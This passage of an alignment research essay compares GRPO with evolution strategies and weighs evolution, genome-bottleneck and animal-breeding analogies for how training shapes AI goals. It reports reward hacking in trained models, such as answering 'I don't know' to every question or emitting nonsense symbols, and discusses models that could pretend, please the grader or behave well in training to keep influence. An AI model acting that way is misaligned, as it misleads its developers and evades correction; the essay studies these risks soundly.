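| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategies, smaller mutations | None | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategies, larger mutations | None | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

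With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced models that answered in short strings of nonsense symbols. The averages in the table exclude those models. Models trained with evolution strategies earned similar rewards without doing this. The proposed explanation is that GRPO samples every word fragment at random, so nonsense symbols have many chances to appear and be reinforced. Evolution strategies reward a trick only if it also works in copies with slightly different parameters, which rules out fragile tricks.

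The evidence for a general difference is weak. The table covers eight runs of evolution strategies on one model, and finding no exploitation in eight runs is compatible with a true exploitation rate of about 30%.

In a clear counterexample, Park and colleagues used evolution strategies to train models to recognise what they know. A model answered a factual question and, in a separate conversation, reported whether it knew the answer. When the reward depended only on whether the report matched the model's performance, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every factual question. As long as it also reported not knowing the answer, its report always matched its performance. A lower learning rate reduced the problem, but accuracy still fell from 42.9% to 35.7%. Rewarding correct answers as well kept accuracy at 41.9%.

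Refusing every question is a simple behaviour that probably survives small changes to the parameters, so averaging over neighbouring models would not discourage it. If that is right, evolution strategies protect only against exploits that such changes would break. The proxy in the red-door maze could easily survive them, since a network that goes to red things may tolerate random changes as well as one that goes to doors.

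### Lost abilities and random drift

Abdi and colleagues also checked whether the models lost other abilities. While training the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown, they tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Under evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. Evolution strategies had changed most of the parameters, while GRPO had left about 95% of them almost unchanged.

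Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. A parameter that doesn't affect the score still moves at every step, as in the example with four copies, by a typical amount of α/√N. These movements have random signs, so over T steps they add up to √T times as much. For d such parameters, the expected squared distance is

α²Td / N

Their model had about 4 billion parameters, with α = 0.00075 and N = 30. After 100 steps the formula gives a distance of 87. The measured distance was 87.3, and GRPO's was 1.0. After 400 steps the formula gives 173, which matches the measurement to the nearest whole number. Almost all of the movement was therefore unrelated to the task. The walk also continues after the model has learned the task, because standardising the scores magnifies the small differences that remain. That would explain the continuing decline on HellaSwag.

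Most of this drift is harmless. When Hoy and colleagues blended the parameters of the two trained models in various proportions, the blended models worked about as well as the originals. But some of the drift seemed to do damage. After training on four tasks in a row, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% under evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% under GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, it gained 2.2 points under evolution strategies and lost 1.3 under GRPO. The model trained by evolution strategies forgot earlier tasks much more when it was trained for 300 steps per task instead of 100.

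Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute the link between drift and forgetting. Their models moved 41 to 44 times as far under evolution strategies as under GRPO, yet mostly kept their other abilities. Undoing the smaller changes, 78% to 93% of the total, had little effect on the trained tasks. They suggest that the models in the earlier study forgot because they overfitted a small training set.

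Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because Abdi and colleagues trained models with both methods on the same 200 examples and only evolution strategies caused forgetting. Ba and colleagues undid the small changes in models that had forgotten little. A better test would undo them in a model that had lost an ability and see whether the ability returned.

Other results suggest the opposite. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) counted the mathematics problems that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters could solve before fine-tuning but not afterwards. Across three benchmarks, the model lost 24 problems with evolution strategies and 106 with reinforcement learning. Another group had already released the reinforcement-learning model, so the two fine-tuned models may have differed in more than the optimiser. Park and colleagues taught a model fictional facts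 before training it to recognise what it knew. Training with PPO and GRPO erased nearly all of those facts, while training with evolution strategies left enough of them to test.

These findings may be compatible. Random drift can damage any ability, including ones far from the trained task, such as everyday common sense. Policy gradient makes smaller and more directed changes, which can overwrite behaviour close to the task. Gradient fine-tuning also drifts, but much more slowly. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning quickly suppresses old behaviour but leaves the internal representations mostly intact, and that accumulated noise erodes them much later.

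The worry for alignment is that evolution strategies could wear away a useful restraint that a model already had, such as refusing dangerous requests, even if losing it never improved the score.

### Variety among correct answers

The optimisers also differ in how many kinds of successful behaviour they preserve. Researchers measure this by asking a model the same question many times and checking whether at least one answer is right. Ba and colleagues trained three models on school mathematics and tested each on six tasks. In 15 of the 18 comparisons, GRPO left the model less likely than before to find a correct answer in either 16 or 32 attempts. For the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the averages were:

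| | Correct in 1 attempt | Correct at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 45.9% | 80.4% |

Hayes and colleagues found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

This fits the earlier result of Barzdukas and colleagues that policy gradient favours whichever successful behaviour starts out more common, crowding out rarer correct solutions. Evolution strategies seem to do this less, which is the closest these experiments come to showing that the optimisers favour different behaviours when rewards are equal. But these behaviours are different ways of reaching a correct sum, so the experiments don't show that the optimisers lead to different goals.

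### An experiment on inner goals

None of these experiments measured inner goals. They scored answers to puzzles and factual questions, and models with different goals could give the same answers to these. Every model had also already learned from a huge amount of human writing, so a few hundred steps of fine-tuning would reveal little about the goals each optimiser produces when it trains a network from scratch.

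The red-door maze would make a better test. Researchers could train small networks from random parameters, rewarding them for reaching a door when every door is red. They would train one group with policy gradients, another with evolution strategies, and a third with a method closer to biology, in which the best networks survive and reproduce with mutations. Training would stop when a network reached the door in, say, 95% of mazes, so that the groups were equally skilled. The test mazes would contain a blue door and a red object that isn't a door, and the researchers would record which one each network approached.

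The experiment would need many runs, because one optimiser's results might vary more than the other's even if the averages agree. In the earlier model with one weight for doors and one for redness, gradient descent starting from zero always gave a blue door a score of 0.5. Evolution strategies would give the same average, but with a learning rate of 0.01 and a population of 30, a typical run would drift about 0.4 from that average after 100,000 steps. Some networks would seek mostly doors and others mostly red things. The researchers would need about 90 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between, for example, 50% and 70% of networks seeking red. A larger population reduces the drift, so repeating the runs with one would help separate the effect of noise from the effect of not computing gradients.

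A version for language models could reuse the three characters from Barzdukas and colleagues. Two of them earn the same reward but start with shares of 15% and 5%. In theory, ordinary policy gradient widens the larger share's lead and the replicator rule preserves it. Evolution strategies follow the gradient on average, so the simplest prediction is that they would widen it too. If they didn't, the likely causes would be drift or the averaging over neighbouring models.

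If all the methods produced red-seekers equally often, that would directly support the inner-goals argument in treating selection and gradient descent alike, at least in this setting. If selection produced more of them, the human example would probably overstate the risk from gradient descent, and if it produced fewer, the example would understate it. Even the survival version would differ from human evolution in one major way, because each network would inherit its parent's parameters almost unchanged, whereas children do not inherit their parents' trained brains.

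## The genome bottleneck and learning within a lifetime

Natural selection acts on the genome, from which each child's brain grows and then learns for itself. Gradient descent changes the trained network directly. Critics of the arguments from evolution say this difference makes it easier to give an AI the intended goals. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude nearly the opposite, arguing that a small genome helped make humans genuinely kind and that an AI trained without one is less likely to be.

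### From a genome to a brain

The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. Each base is one of four types, which takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome takes up about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model discussed in an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has 405 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much.

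*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares how much information a genome can hold with how much is needed to list the connections in a brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Listing their connections takes about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million bits. The human cortex has around 10 billion neurons, and listing their connections would take at least a million billion bits, which is 100,000 to a million times what the human genome can hold. The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain instead of a full list of connections. Such rules can be short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

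In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) called this limit the genomic bottleneck and argued that much useful behaviour is innate despite it. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and pups reared by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Many abilities combine inheritance with learning. Human infants, for example, can tell faces apart soon after birth but have to learn the particular faces around them.

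### The case for comparing training with a lifetime

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that AI training corresponds to the learning a brain does during life. Byrnes's example is an agent that learns to play Pac-Man:

| Human intelligence | Pac-Man agent |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code for training and running the agent |
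| Learning during life | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

The table omits natural selection because engineers do the equivalent work when they choose the network's architecture, learning rule and reward. Byrnes expects them to keep doing it. Automated search suits programs that run quickly but are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. It suits learning algorithms poorly, because one run can take weeks and the algorithm rests on a few general principles that people can work out.

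On this view, the mismatch between fitness and human desires is a warning for an engineer who can choose the architecture and the reward but can never adjust the trained network, whereas AI developers can adjust it.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, applies the same idea to the inner-goals argument, which treats modern humans as a system trained in ancestral conditions and then placed in new ones. Pope instead regards ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs on different data, because each modern brain learned in modern conditions.

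This is right about learned desires, but the innate part did carry over. Sucralose tastes good to a modern child because the child inherited a sweetness detector that worked well when sweet things contained sugar. The closest parallel in AI is a developer who reuses an old reward function in a new training environment. That is a real failure, but the remedy is a better reward function. It is weaker evidence about whether a finished model will change its behaviour after release.

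A recent simulation separates the effects of a small genome from those of the layer of learning between genome and behaviour, two causes that are easy to confuse. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) trained each network in a population by gradient descent, then scored it, and bred the next generation from the best performers' starting weights, so offspring inherited nothing their parents had learned. The genome was not small, because it contained every starting weight.

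In a pole-balancing task, networks produced by ordinary selection or ordinary gradient descent kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps. Networks selected for how well they performed after learning lasted about 5 steps when tested without learning, no better than untrained networks. In a second task, linking items to their attributes, 4,000 generations of this kind of selection cut the training needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148. Selection had improved the networks' ability to learn without giving them the skill itself. Both tasks are simple, and the reviewers at *eLife*, which published the study, call its evidence incomplete. Still, the study suggests that learning within a lifetime can weaken selection's control over the finished mind even when the genome has ample capacity.

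The comparison depends on how much of a mind is learned. In a discussion under CuriousApe11 (2023), *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, Byrnes attributes part of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares to this question. He places them closer to psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who give learning a smaller role. If Pinker's side is right, the genome resembles a partly trained network more than code. Mitchell and Cheney's *The Genomic Code* (2024) gives natural selection the role of training. It describes the genome as a compressed model of the organism, with weights that selection adjusts. The deer mice fit this account well, but human tastes in music or careers fit Byrnes's better.

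### How innate rewards reach learned concepts

A genome also has trouble attaching a reward to anything the brain has yet to learn. Alex Turner, in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, compares this problem to the one facing a developer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will probably form a concept of a tree, but nobody can say before training which parameters will encode it.

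Nerve cells from the eye grow in predictable places, so genes can wire them to a detector for a simple visual pattern and wire that detector to a reward. This is harder to do for the concept of death, or of a cheating partner, because it has no predictable location in the brain. It is even harder given that functional areas develop quite differently in people born blind, so a circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it. Turner puts the chance that the genome directly accesses several such concepts at about 3%.

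Commenters on the essay describe two ways around the problem. The first uses a temporary proxy, as in newly hatched chicks. A chick has an innate circuit that responds to large moving things nearby, normally a parent, and its brain then learns to recognise that parent in detail. This method is simple but easy to fool, and chicks have become attached to humans and even gliders. The second uses signals from inside the body. Circuits that regulate responses to hunger and danger are older than the cortex. If the cortex learns partly by predicting their signals, its concept of food will become linked to hunger wherever in the brain the concept forms. Turner agrees that the older circuits exist but asks for evidence that they reach abstract concepts.

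Byrnes has a more detailed theory, which Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains. A "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions. A "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, builds a model of the world from experience. Circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors each use many learned concepts to predict one innate reaction, such as laughter. Connections that improve the prediction survive and the others weaken. A baby laughs when tickled because the situation combines mild signs of danger with overall safety. As the child learns more abstract kinds of threat and safety, the same assessor starts responding to jokes. Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) sketches how compassion and a sense of justice might develop in a similar way. According to Asterisk, the details of the theory are far from validated.

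All of these routes need an innate signal that accompanies the concept. Fitness had no such signal, and early humans had no concept of fitness to attach one to. Even with both the signal and the concept, working out how every action affected reproduction would have been too demanding, as Page (2026) argues in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*.

A language model, by contrast, has already learned about its developers' aims from text, and a model that can explain those aims in detail must represent them in some form. Because gradient descent adjusts every parameter, it can strengthen the connection between that representation and the model's behaviour wherever that connection lies. This largely removes the obstacle that Turner describes for the genome.

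### Why a concept is not yet a goal

It is possible to represent an aim without pursuing it. For example, people who understand evolution still use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a model that learns to predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk. In the same way, a model can predict friendly behaviour without being friendly.

The small network that scored doors and redness can show what a concept does contribute. Suppose its two inputs now represent what the developers intend and what the grader approves of, and the two always agree in training. Approval has a signal strength of 1 and intent a strength of s. If both weights start at zero, plain gradient descent ends with intent supplying s²/(s² + 1) of the final score and approval supplying the rest.

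| Strength of the signal for intent | Share of the score from intent | Share from approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no concept) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |

Early humans were in the top row for fitness, and no amount of training would have moved them out of it. A language model is in a lower row. It can learn the intended goal, but it always gives approval some weight until training includes cases where the two disagree. The calculation holds the signals fixed, whereas a deep network also changes its representations as it learns.

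### Networks grown from small genomes

Several groups have built artificial versions of the genome bottleneck. Shuvaev and colleagues used a small network as the genome and a large one as the brain. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the whole large network.

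The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, restarted the large network from the weights the small one generated, and repeated the cycle. They then measured the generated network's accuracy before any further training. Random guessing would have been right 10% of the time.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
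|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Shuffling the generated weights for the digit task reduced accuracy to chance, so the small network had captured a pattern of connections and not just their typical size. In the video game BeamRider, initial performance stayed close to its best up to about 3,500-fold compression.

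Compression did not reliably produce knowledge that carried over to new tasks. Early layers generated from the photograph task helped a network learn to read house numbers faster than directly copied layers did. With only the first layer transferred, the network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data instead of 4.8. But the last two layers slowed learning, and a network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing more slowly than one that started at random.

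The result most relevant to alignment came from a simulated cheetah that earned reward for moving forward quickly. Ordinary networks often learned to make it tumble on its head or slide on its back, while networks compressed through the bottleneck made it run normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks adapted much faster, because the ordinary networks' odd gaits worked badly and took time to unlearn.

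This is limited evidence that a bottleneck can prevent a model from exploiting its reward, because compression was only 4.9-fold and the training curves come from four runs. The reward measured speed and did not favour running over sliding. Compression seems to have favoured a simpler gait, which happened to be the one the researchers wanted.

Later work supports the link between small genomes and regular structure. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built networks from copies of one module to solve memory tasks of increasing length. Their hardest version links 39 modules in a chain. With 80 neurons per module, training the links directly means adjusting 243,200 weights. A small network could generate the links instead, and its size hardly grew with the length of the task. The generated links followed similar patterns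 from one module to the next, unlike those trained directly. With smaller modules, the generated networks also withstood random damage better than the directly trained ones. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes another version of the bottleneck, in which the genome encodes a range of likely strengths for each connection, and treats compression in general as a protection against overfitting.

Shuvaev's and Hamidi's groups both trained their artificial genomes with gradient descent. In Shuvaev's version the genome even copied weights that the large network had learned, which organisms cannot do. Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022), whose work *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) summarises, instead used evolution strategies to search for connection probabilities between cell types, and obtained networks with some innate control of movement. So compact wiring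 rules can emerge without gradients, though all these artificial genomes compress their networks far less than the human genome compresses the cortex.

### Whether simplicity favours kindness

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about kindness starts from the fact that ancestral humans did better if others saw them as good friends. Genes that build a real friend are a simple way to achieve this. Genes that build a skilled pretender would have to encode something like a complete guide to lying, including when it is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think the genome had no room for such a guide, whereas gradient descent can store a vast number of separate conversational patterns.

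Natural selection and gradient descent both tend towards simple solutions to some extent. For genomes, this is partly because more genomes produce a simple body plan than a complex one. Suppose genomes are 20 bits long and a simple body plan depends on only 8 bits. The other 12 can take any values, so 4,096 genomes produce that plan, compared with only one for a plan that depends on all 20 bits. Random mutation will produce the simple plan thousands of times as often, before selection has any effect.

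Neural networks have the same bias. Suppose a single artificial neuron has two yes-or-no inputs and fires if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, with w₁, w₂ and b chosen at random between −1 and 1. Two inputs allow 16 rules. "Always fire" and "never fire" each come up 27% of the time, compared with about 6% if all the rules were equally likely. "Fire if exactly one input is on" never comes up, because it takes more than one neuron to implement.

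The genome's size limit can rule out a solution that a bias towards shorter solutions would only make less likely. If a real friend takes 12 bits to specify and a skilled pretender takes 30, a 20-bit genome cannot encode the pretender, however much pretending would increase fitness. A network with room for both may still be biased towards the shorter solution, but enough reward for pretending can outweigh that bias. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about this difference, and the cheetah experiment is a small example of it.

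The step from simplicity to kindness is weaker. Every animal has a genome bottleneck, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention that lions routinely kill other lions' cubs. A bottleneck favours simple drives, which may be kind or cruel depending on how the species lives. Caring about a friend also may not be simple for a genome to specify, because genes can't easily refer to the concept of a friend. More plausibly, innate circuits respond to faces, voices and familiarity, and kindness develops from those responses.

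What counts as simple also depends on what the system already contains. A language model has a detailed concept of honesty before reinforcement learning begins, so learning "say what is true" may take only a small change to its parameters, and learning "say what is true unless a lie would go unnoticed" would then take a larger one. That favours the optimists, but "say what the grader will like" may be about as simple as "say what is true", so a preference for simplicity may not favour either of those two.

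The critics' claim that removing the bottleneck makes goals easier to instil is therefore true but incomplete. Because gradient descent can adjust every parameter directly, it can instil goals that a genome could not specify, but it can also produce exceptions, tricks and special cases. Which of these a model acquires depends on what its training rewards.

Losing the evolutionary route to kindness would matter less if AI could be safe without human-like kindness. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that developers mainly need models that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power. A model could do both for reasons no human would share. Similarly, image classifiers make some mistakes no person would make but are reliable enough to use. Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and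 finds it alarming to depend on such motives in systems smarter than people.

### What human learning predicts about AI

If training resembles a human lifetime, people's relationship to their own innate rewards is better evidence about AI than their relationship to genetic fitness. People come to value particular things that accompanied reward, such as a dog, a craft or a friend, but usually not the activity of the brain's reward circuits itself. Most would refuse a device that stimulated those circuits directly if using it meant that a relative would die.

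The comparison therefore predicts that a model's goals will concern things it could represent when reward arrived, and that someone who knew its training could often guess them. This is less alarming than unpredictable alien preferences, but there is still a mismatch, because the learned goals differ from the reward and people keep pursuing them when the two conflict. In the discussion under CuriousApe11's question, Byrnes similarly concedes that a model trained on a reward need not have the explicit goal of maximising it, and that evolution is a good example of why.

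The comparison also has weaknesses. Because people share nearly the same innate reactions, the billions of human lives we can learn from are not independent tests. Those reactions are elaborate. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that help it learn from different aspects of its situation, according to Asterisk. Byrnes expects the human brain to have hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors. Selection tuned this machinery over a very long time, whereas AI developers have had a few years to design their rewards. A good upbringing might work only on a brain that already has such machinery, much as the fostered deer mice still dug the burrows typical of their own species.

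Language models also learn in a different order from children. A child wants food and comfort from birth and learns language while pursuing them. A language model first learns to predict the writing of many people with conflicting aims, and is trained with rewards later. How children learn is therefore weak evidence about which of those aims, if any, the model will adopt.

The human brain keeps learning throughout life, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. Asterisk acknowledges that if language models can reach general intelligence with fixed parameters, Byrnes's theory of the brain has little relevance to their safety. Such a model can still learn a new task from examples in its prompt. Gradient descent produced that ability to learn, much as natural selection produced the brain's, so in this respect the original comparison with evolution fits better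 than the rival one.

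## What humans and bred animals show about choosing the objective

In the inner-goals argument, humans count as a failure because natural selection favoured fitness, yet people use contraception. Whether this is fair depends on what evolution's objective was, and nobody chose one. Animal breeders do choose an objective, as AI developers do, so some critics think dogs, foxes and hens are better evidence about AI training than humans are.

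### Whether fitness is a target

Biologists work out fitness from which organisms reproduced. Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that selection is "for" the trait itself.

Sotala's example is a breeder who owns 100 moths and likes light ones. One gene controls colour, and 60% of its copies are the light version. The breeder breeds from all 36 moths with two light copies, 36 of the 48 with one of each, and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. In the next generation 67.5% of the copies are light, so the light version's relative fitness is 67.5/60, or 1.125. The dark version's is 32.5/40, or about 0.81.

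The breeder wanted light moths, and the 1.125 measures how strongly the breeding favoured them. If the breeder had wanted dark moths and reversed the proportions, the dark version would have had a relative fitness of 1.21. "Selected for fitness" describes both programmes, so we can't predict from that phrase which moths either would produce. Selection by birds in England also changed direction. They ate mostly dark moths while tree trunks were pale, mostly light ones once soot had blackened the trunks, and mostly dark ones again after the air cleared.

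Sotala concludes that nobody should have expected selection to produce minds that want fitness. But people do still want many of the particular things that selection favoured, such as the survival of their children. Sotala also concludes that an AI should stick to what it was trained for even more reliably than people have, because developers can hold their criterion constant, which natural selection never does.

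The first conclusion seems right, but the second doesn't fully follow, because a training record doesn't determine which trait selection favoured. In the red-door maze, an agent that seeks red things is still doing what succeeded in training, but it isn't the agent its developers wanted. The criterion can change in AI too, because developers revise their graders and some models train against other models whose behaviour keeps changing.

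### Whether humans fail it

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), by contrast, accepts that evolution has something like an objective and argues that humans meet it extremely well. Measured by copies of their genes, humans outnumber a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. That figure is plausible, since there are over 8 billion people and at most about 300,000 wild chimpanzees. Cannell adds that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species, but none have been found.

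The absence of ruins is weak evidence because, as far as anyone knows, only one species on Earth has built a technological culture, and that culture has not failed so far.

Commenters on the essay mostly criticised the measure. Selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. Sotala gives a textbook case in which some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. Suppose a population of bushes exactly replaces itself. A tree always leaves 10% more offspring than a bush beside it, but once every plant is a tree, shade cuts every plant's offspring by 20%. Normal selection leads the trees to take over, and the resulting forest shrinks because it leaves only 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 offspring per plant.

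By the relative measure, most people do badly. In the first half of the twentieth century, married women in the Hutterite farming communities of North America averaged about ten children. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world average at 2.25 births per woman in 2024, less than a quarter of that and down from 3.3 in 1990. Few women who could have ten children try to. More than half of all countries are now below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself. South Korea's rate was 0.75 in 2024. At that rate, each generation is little more than a third the size of the one before.

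One commenter answered that selection will correct this, because groups with more children will make up more of the future population. That may well happen, but world fertility fell by nearly a third in about one generation, and genes can't change nearly that fast.

Sotala disputes that contraception broke a link that had held until then, because people limited their families long before modern contraception, including by infanticide and neglect. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. On this account, humans evolved to weigh having children against other things, and people in rich societies still do so.

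This is a better description of human motives than "evolution gave us a sex drive and then condoms arrived", but following the same rule no longer reliably increases reproductive success. A forager who spaced births widely may have raised more surviving children that way, whereas a couple in Seoul who stop at one could almost certainly raise a second to adulthood.

Even sucralose is an ambiguous example of humans departing from evolution's objective. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that obesity harms health and fertility, so a sweetener without calories may improve reproductive success, even though it lacks the calories that were a proxy for it.

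| Measure | How humans do |
|---|---|
| Number alive, compared with other apes | Extremely well |
| Share of the next generation's genes, compared with what people could achieve | Poorly |
| Pursuit of particular things that selection favoured, such as sex and care of children | Fairly well |
| Wanting to spread one's genes for its own sake | Rarely |
| Survival of the population in the long run | Unknown |

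The inner-goals argument depends only on the fourth row. Cannell's evidence bears on whether such a mismatch has to end in disaster, and the mismatch between human goals and genetic fitness hasn't so far. But evolution has no interests, so nobody is worse off when a couple chooses to have no children. Developers and users could lose a great deal to an AI that served their interests only as loosely as human behavior serves genetic fitness.

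High numbers are an odd test of success in any case. Chickens outnumber people by about three to one, because people breed them.

### The argument from breeding

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the best-known case for comparing training to animal breeding in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky. He considers breeding a closer analogy than natural selection, which he calls "a relatively weak analogy for ML training", mainly because people can shape training deliberately. If humans were bred for friendliness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), he thinks they would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the range of behaviour that humans show now. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities.

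Christiano presents this as a tentative judgement, offers little argument for it, and expects the method to fail eventually. In the same post, he agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of disempowering humanity, and that a capable system with almost any motive might behave well in training to keep its influence. The breeding comparison mostly affects when to expect trouble and how much people could do beforehand.

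*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses dogs to develop the idea. Breeders choose the conditions animals live in as well as which ones reproduce, much as developers choose a model's training text and tasks. Dogs have lower resting levels of stress hormones than wolves and release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, in response to human faces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of the exceptions were bred for aggression. The post argues that gradient descent should do better than breeding because it corrects each parameter directly and can work with concepts that no genome encodes.

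It also compares breeding with upbringing. Parents can't change what a child's brain finds rewarding, which sometimes includes cruelty or cheating, whereas breeders and AI developers can choose what to reward.

The post acknowledges that its example has limits, since a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might replace humans with better owners. Dogs are also a less clear example than the post suggests. People didn't plan the early stages of dog domestication, and the wolves that tolerated humans may have largely selected themselves.

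Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has made a different pessimistic argument, that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection and so make them selfish. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper by philosophers, replies that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it, and that AI development so far looks like domestication. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) says that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. The comparison with domestication would therefore not be reassuring about systems that copied and modified themselves without anyone's permission.

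Yudkowsky and Soares don't appear to have answered the breeding argument directly, although their book devotes a chapter to the comparison with natural selection. A member of their institute's staff has offered a personal answer, using tigers as an example. Tigers are bright orange because their prey can barely tell orange from green. Selection controlled how tigers look to deer but left how they look to humans free to vary. The staff member argues that people who select AI systems will likewise control only what they think to check, and that a breeder starts from a familiar animal that can vary in fairly predictable ways, whereas a neural network could turn out far stranger.

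The tiger illustrates an unmonitored trait well, but it doesn't show how often such traits are dangerous. Developers have an advantage here over deer and dog breeders, because they can specify the right output for billions of different inputs. This lets them train a model to use English, which nobody could breed a dog to speak.

### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for friendliness in Siberia. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and later took it over, describes it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The team started with 30 male foxes and 100 females, mostly from a commercial fur farm. Once a month, an experimenter offered each pup food while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the team graded the foxes, from those that fled or bit to an "elite" that whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. Usually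 no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females went on to breed. The team gave the foxes no training and little human contact, so that any change would come from inheritance.

The share of elite pups rose from 18% in the tenth generation to 35% in the twentieth, and reached 70% to 80% after 30 to 35 generations. Another line, which the institute bred for aggression, became more aggressive.

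Other traits changed as well, although tameness was the only criterion:

| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Other farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patch on the head | 12.4% | 0.7% |
| Tail curled in a circle | 9.4% | 0.8% |
| Floppy ears | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Popular accounts often feature the floppy ears, which hardly changed. The patches and curled tails may be correlated responses, in which genes for tameness also affect coat and tail. They may also have spread by chance, since a rare trait can become common in a small breeding population without being selected for.

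In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Lord, Larson and colleagues traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from the 1920s already show tame foxes and spotted coats. The experiment therefore didn't turn wild animals into tame ones in a few decades. Trut and colleagues replied that most of the foxes Belyaev started with were still fearful or aggressive towards people.

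The criticism weakens the claim that tameness brings a standard package of other traits. It affects the main result much less, because the tame and aggressive lines diverged from similar farm stock. It may even make the foxes a closer parallel to language models. Selection took a kind of behaviour that earlier breeding had already produced and made it common, and reinforcement learning can do the same with behaviour that a model picked up from text.

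What the foxes came to want is less clear. The test measured how a fox reacted to a hand at its cage, and the elite foxes evidently enjoy human company. But enjoying human company falls short of caring what happens to people, and the test could not distinguish the two.

### Hens chosen singly or by the cage

Experiments on laying hens show how much depends on what the breeder measures. Farms often keep several hens in a cage, where they may peck one another to death. In 1982 William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began a breeding programme in which each cage held a family of hens with the same father, and he kept or rejected each family as a unit.

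In *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996), Muir reports that annual eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 over the experiment, mostly because the hens lived longer. Yearly mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third. A fall that steep in a single generation is suspicious. Muir kept the unselected comparison hens in single cages, so comparing the two groups can't rule out that conditions in the shared cages also improved.

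Craig and Muir ran a more convincing side-by-side test, putting three kinds of hen, with untrimmed beaks, in cages of twelve. About 20% of the group-selected hens died, compared with 54% of unselected hens and 89% of hens from a commercial strain that breeders had selected for individual egg-laying.

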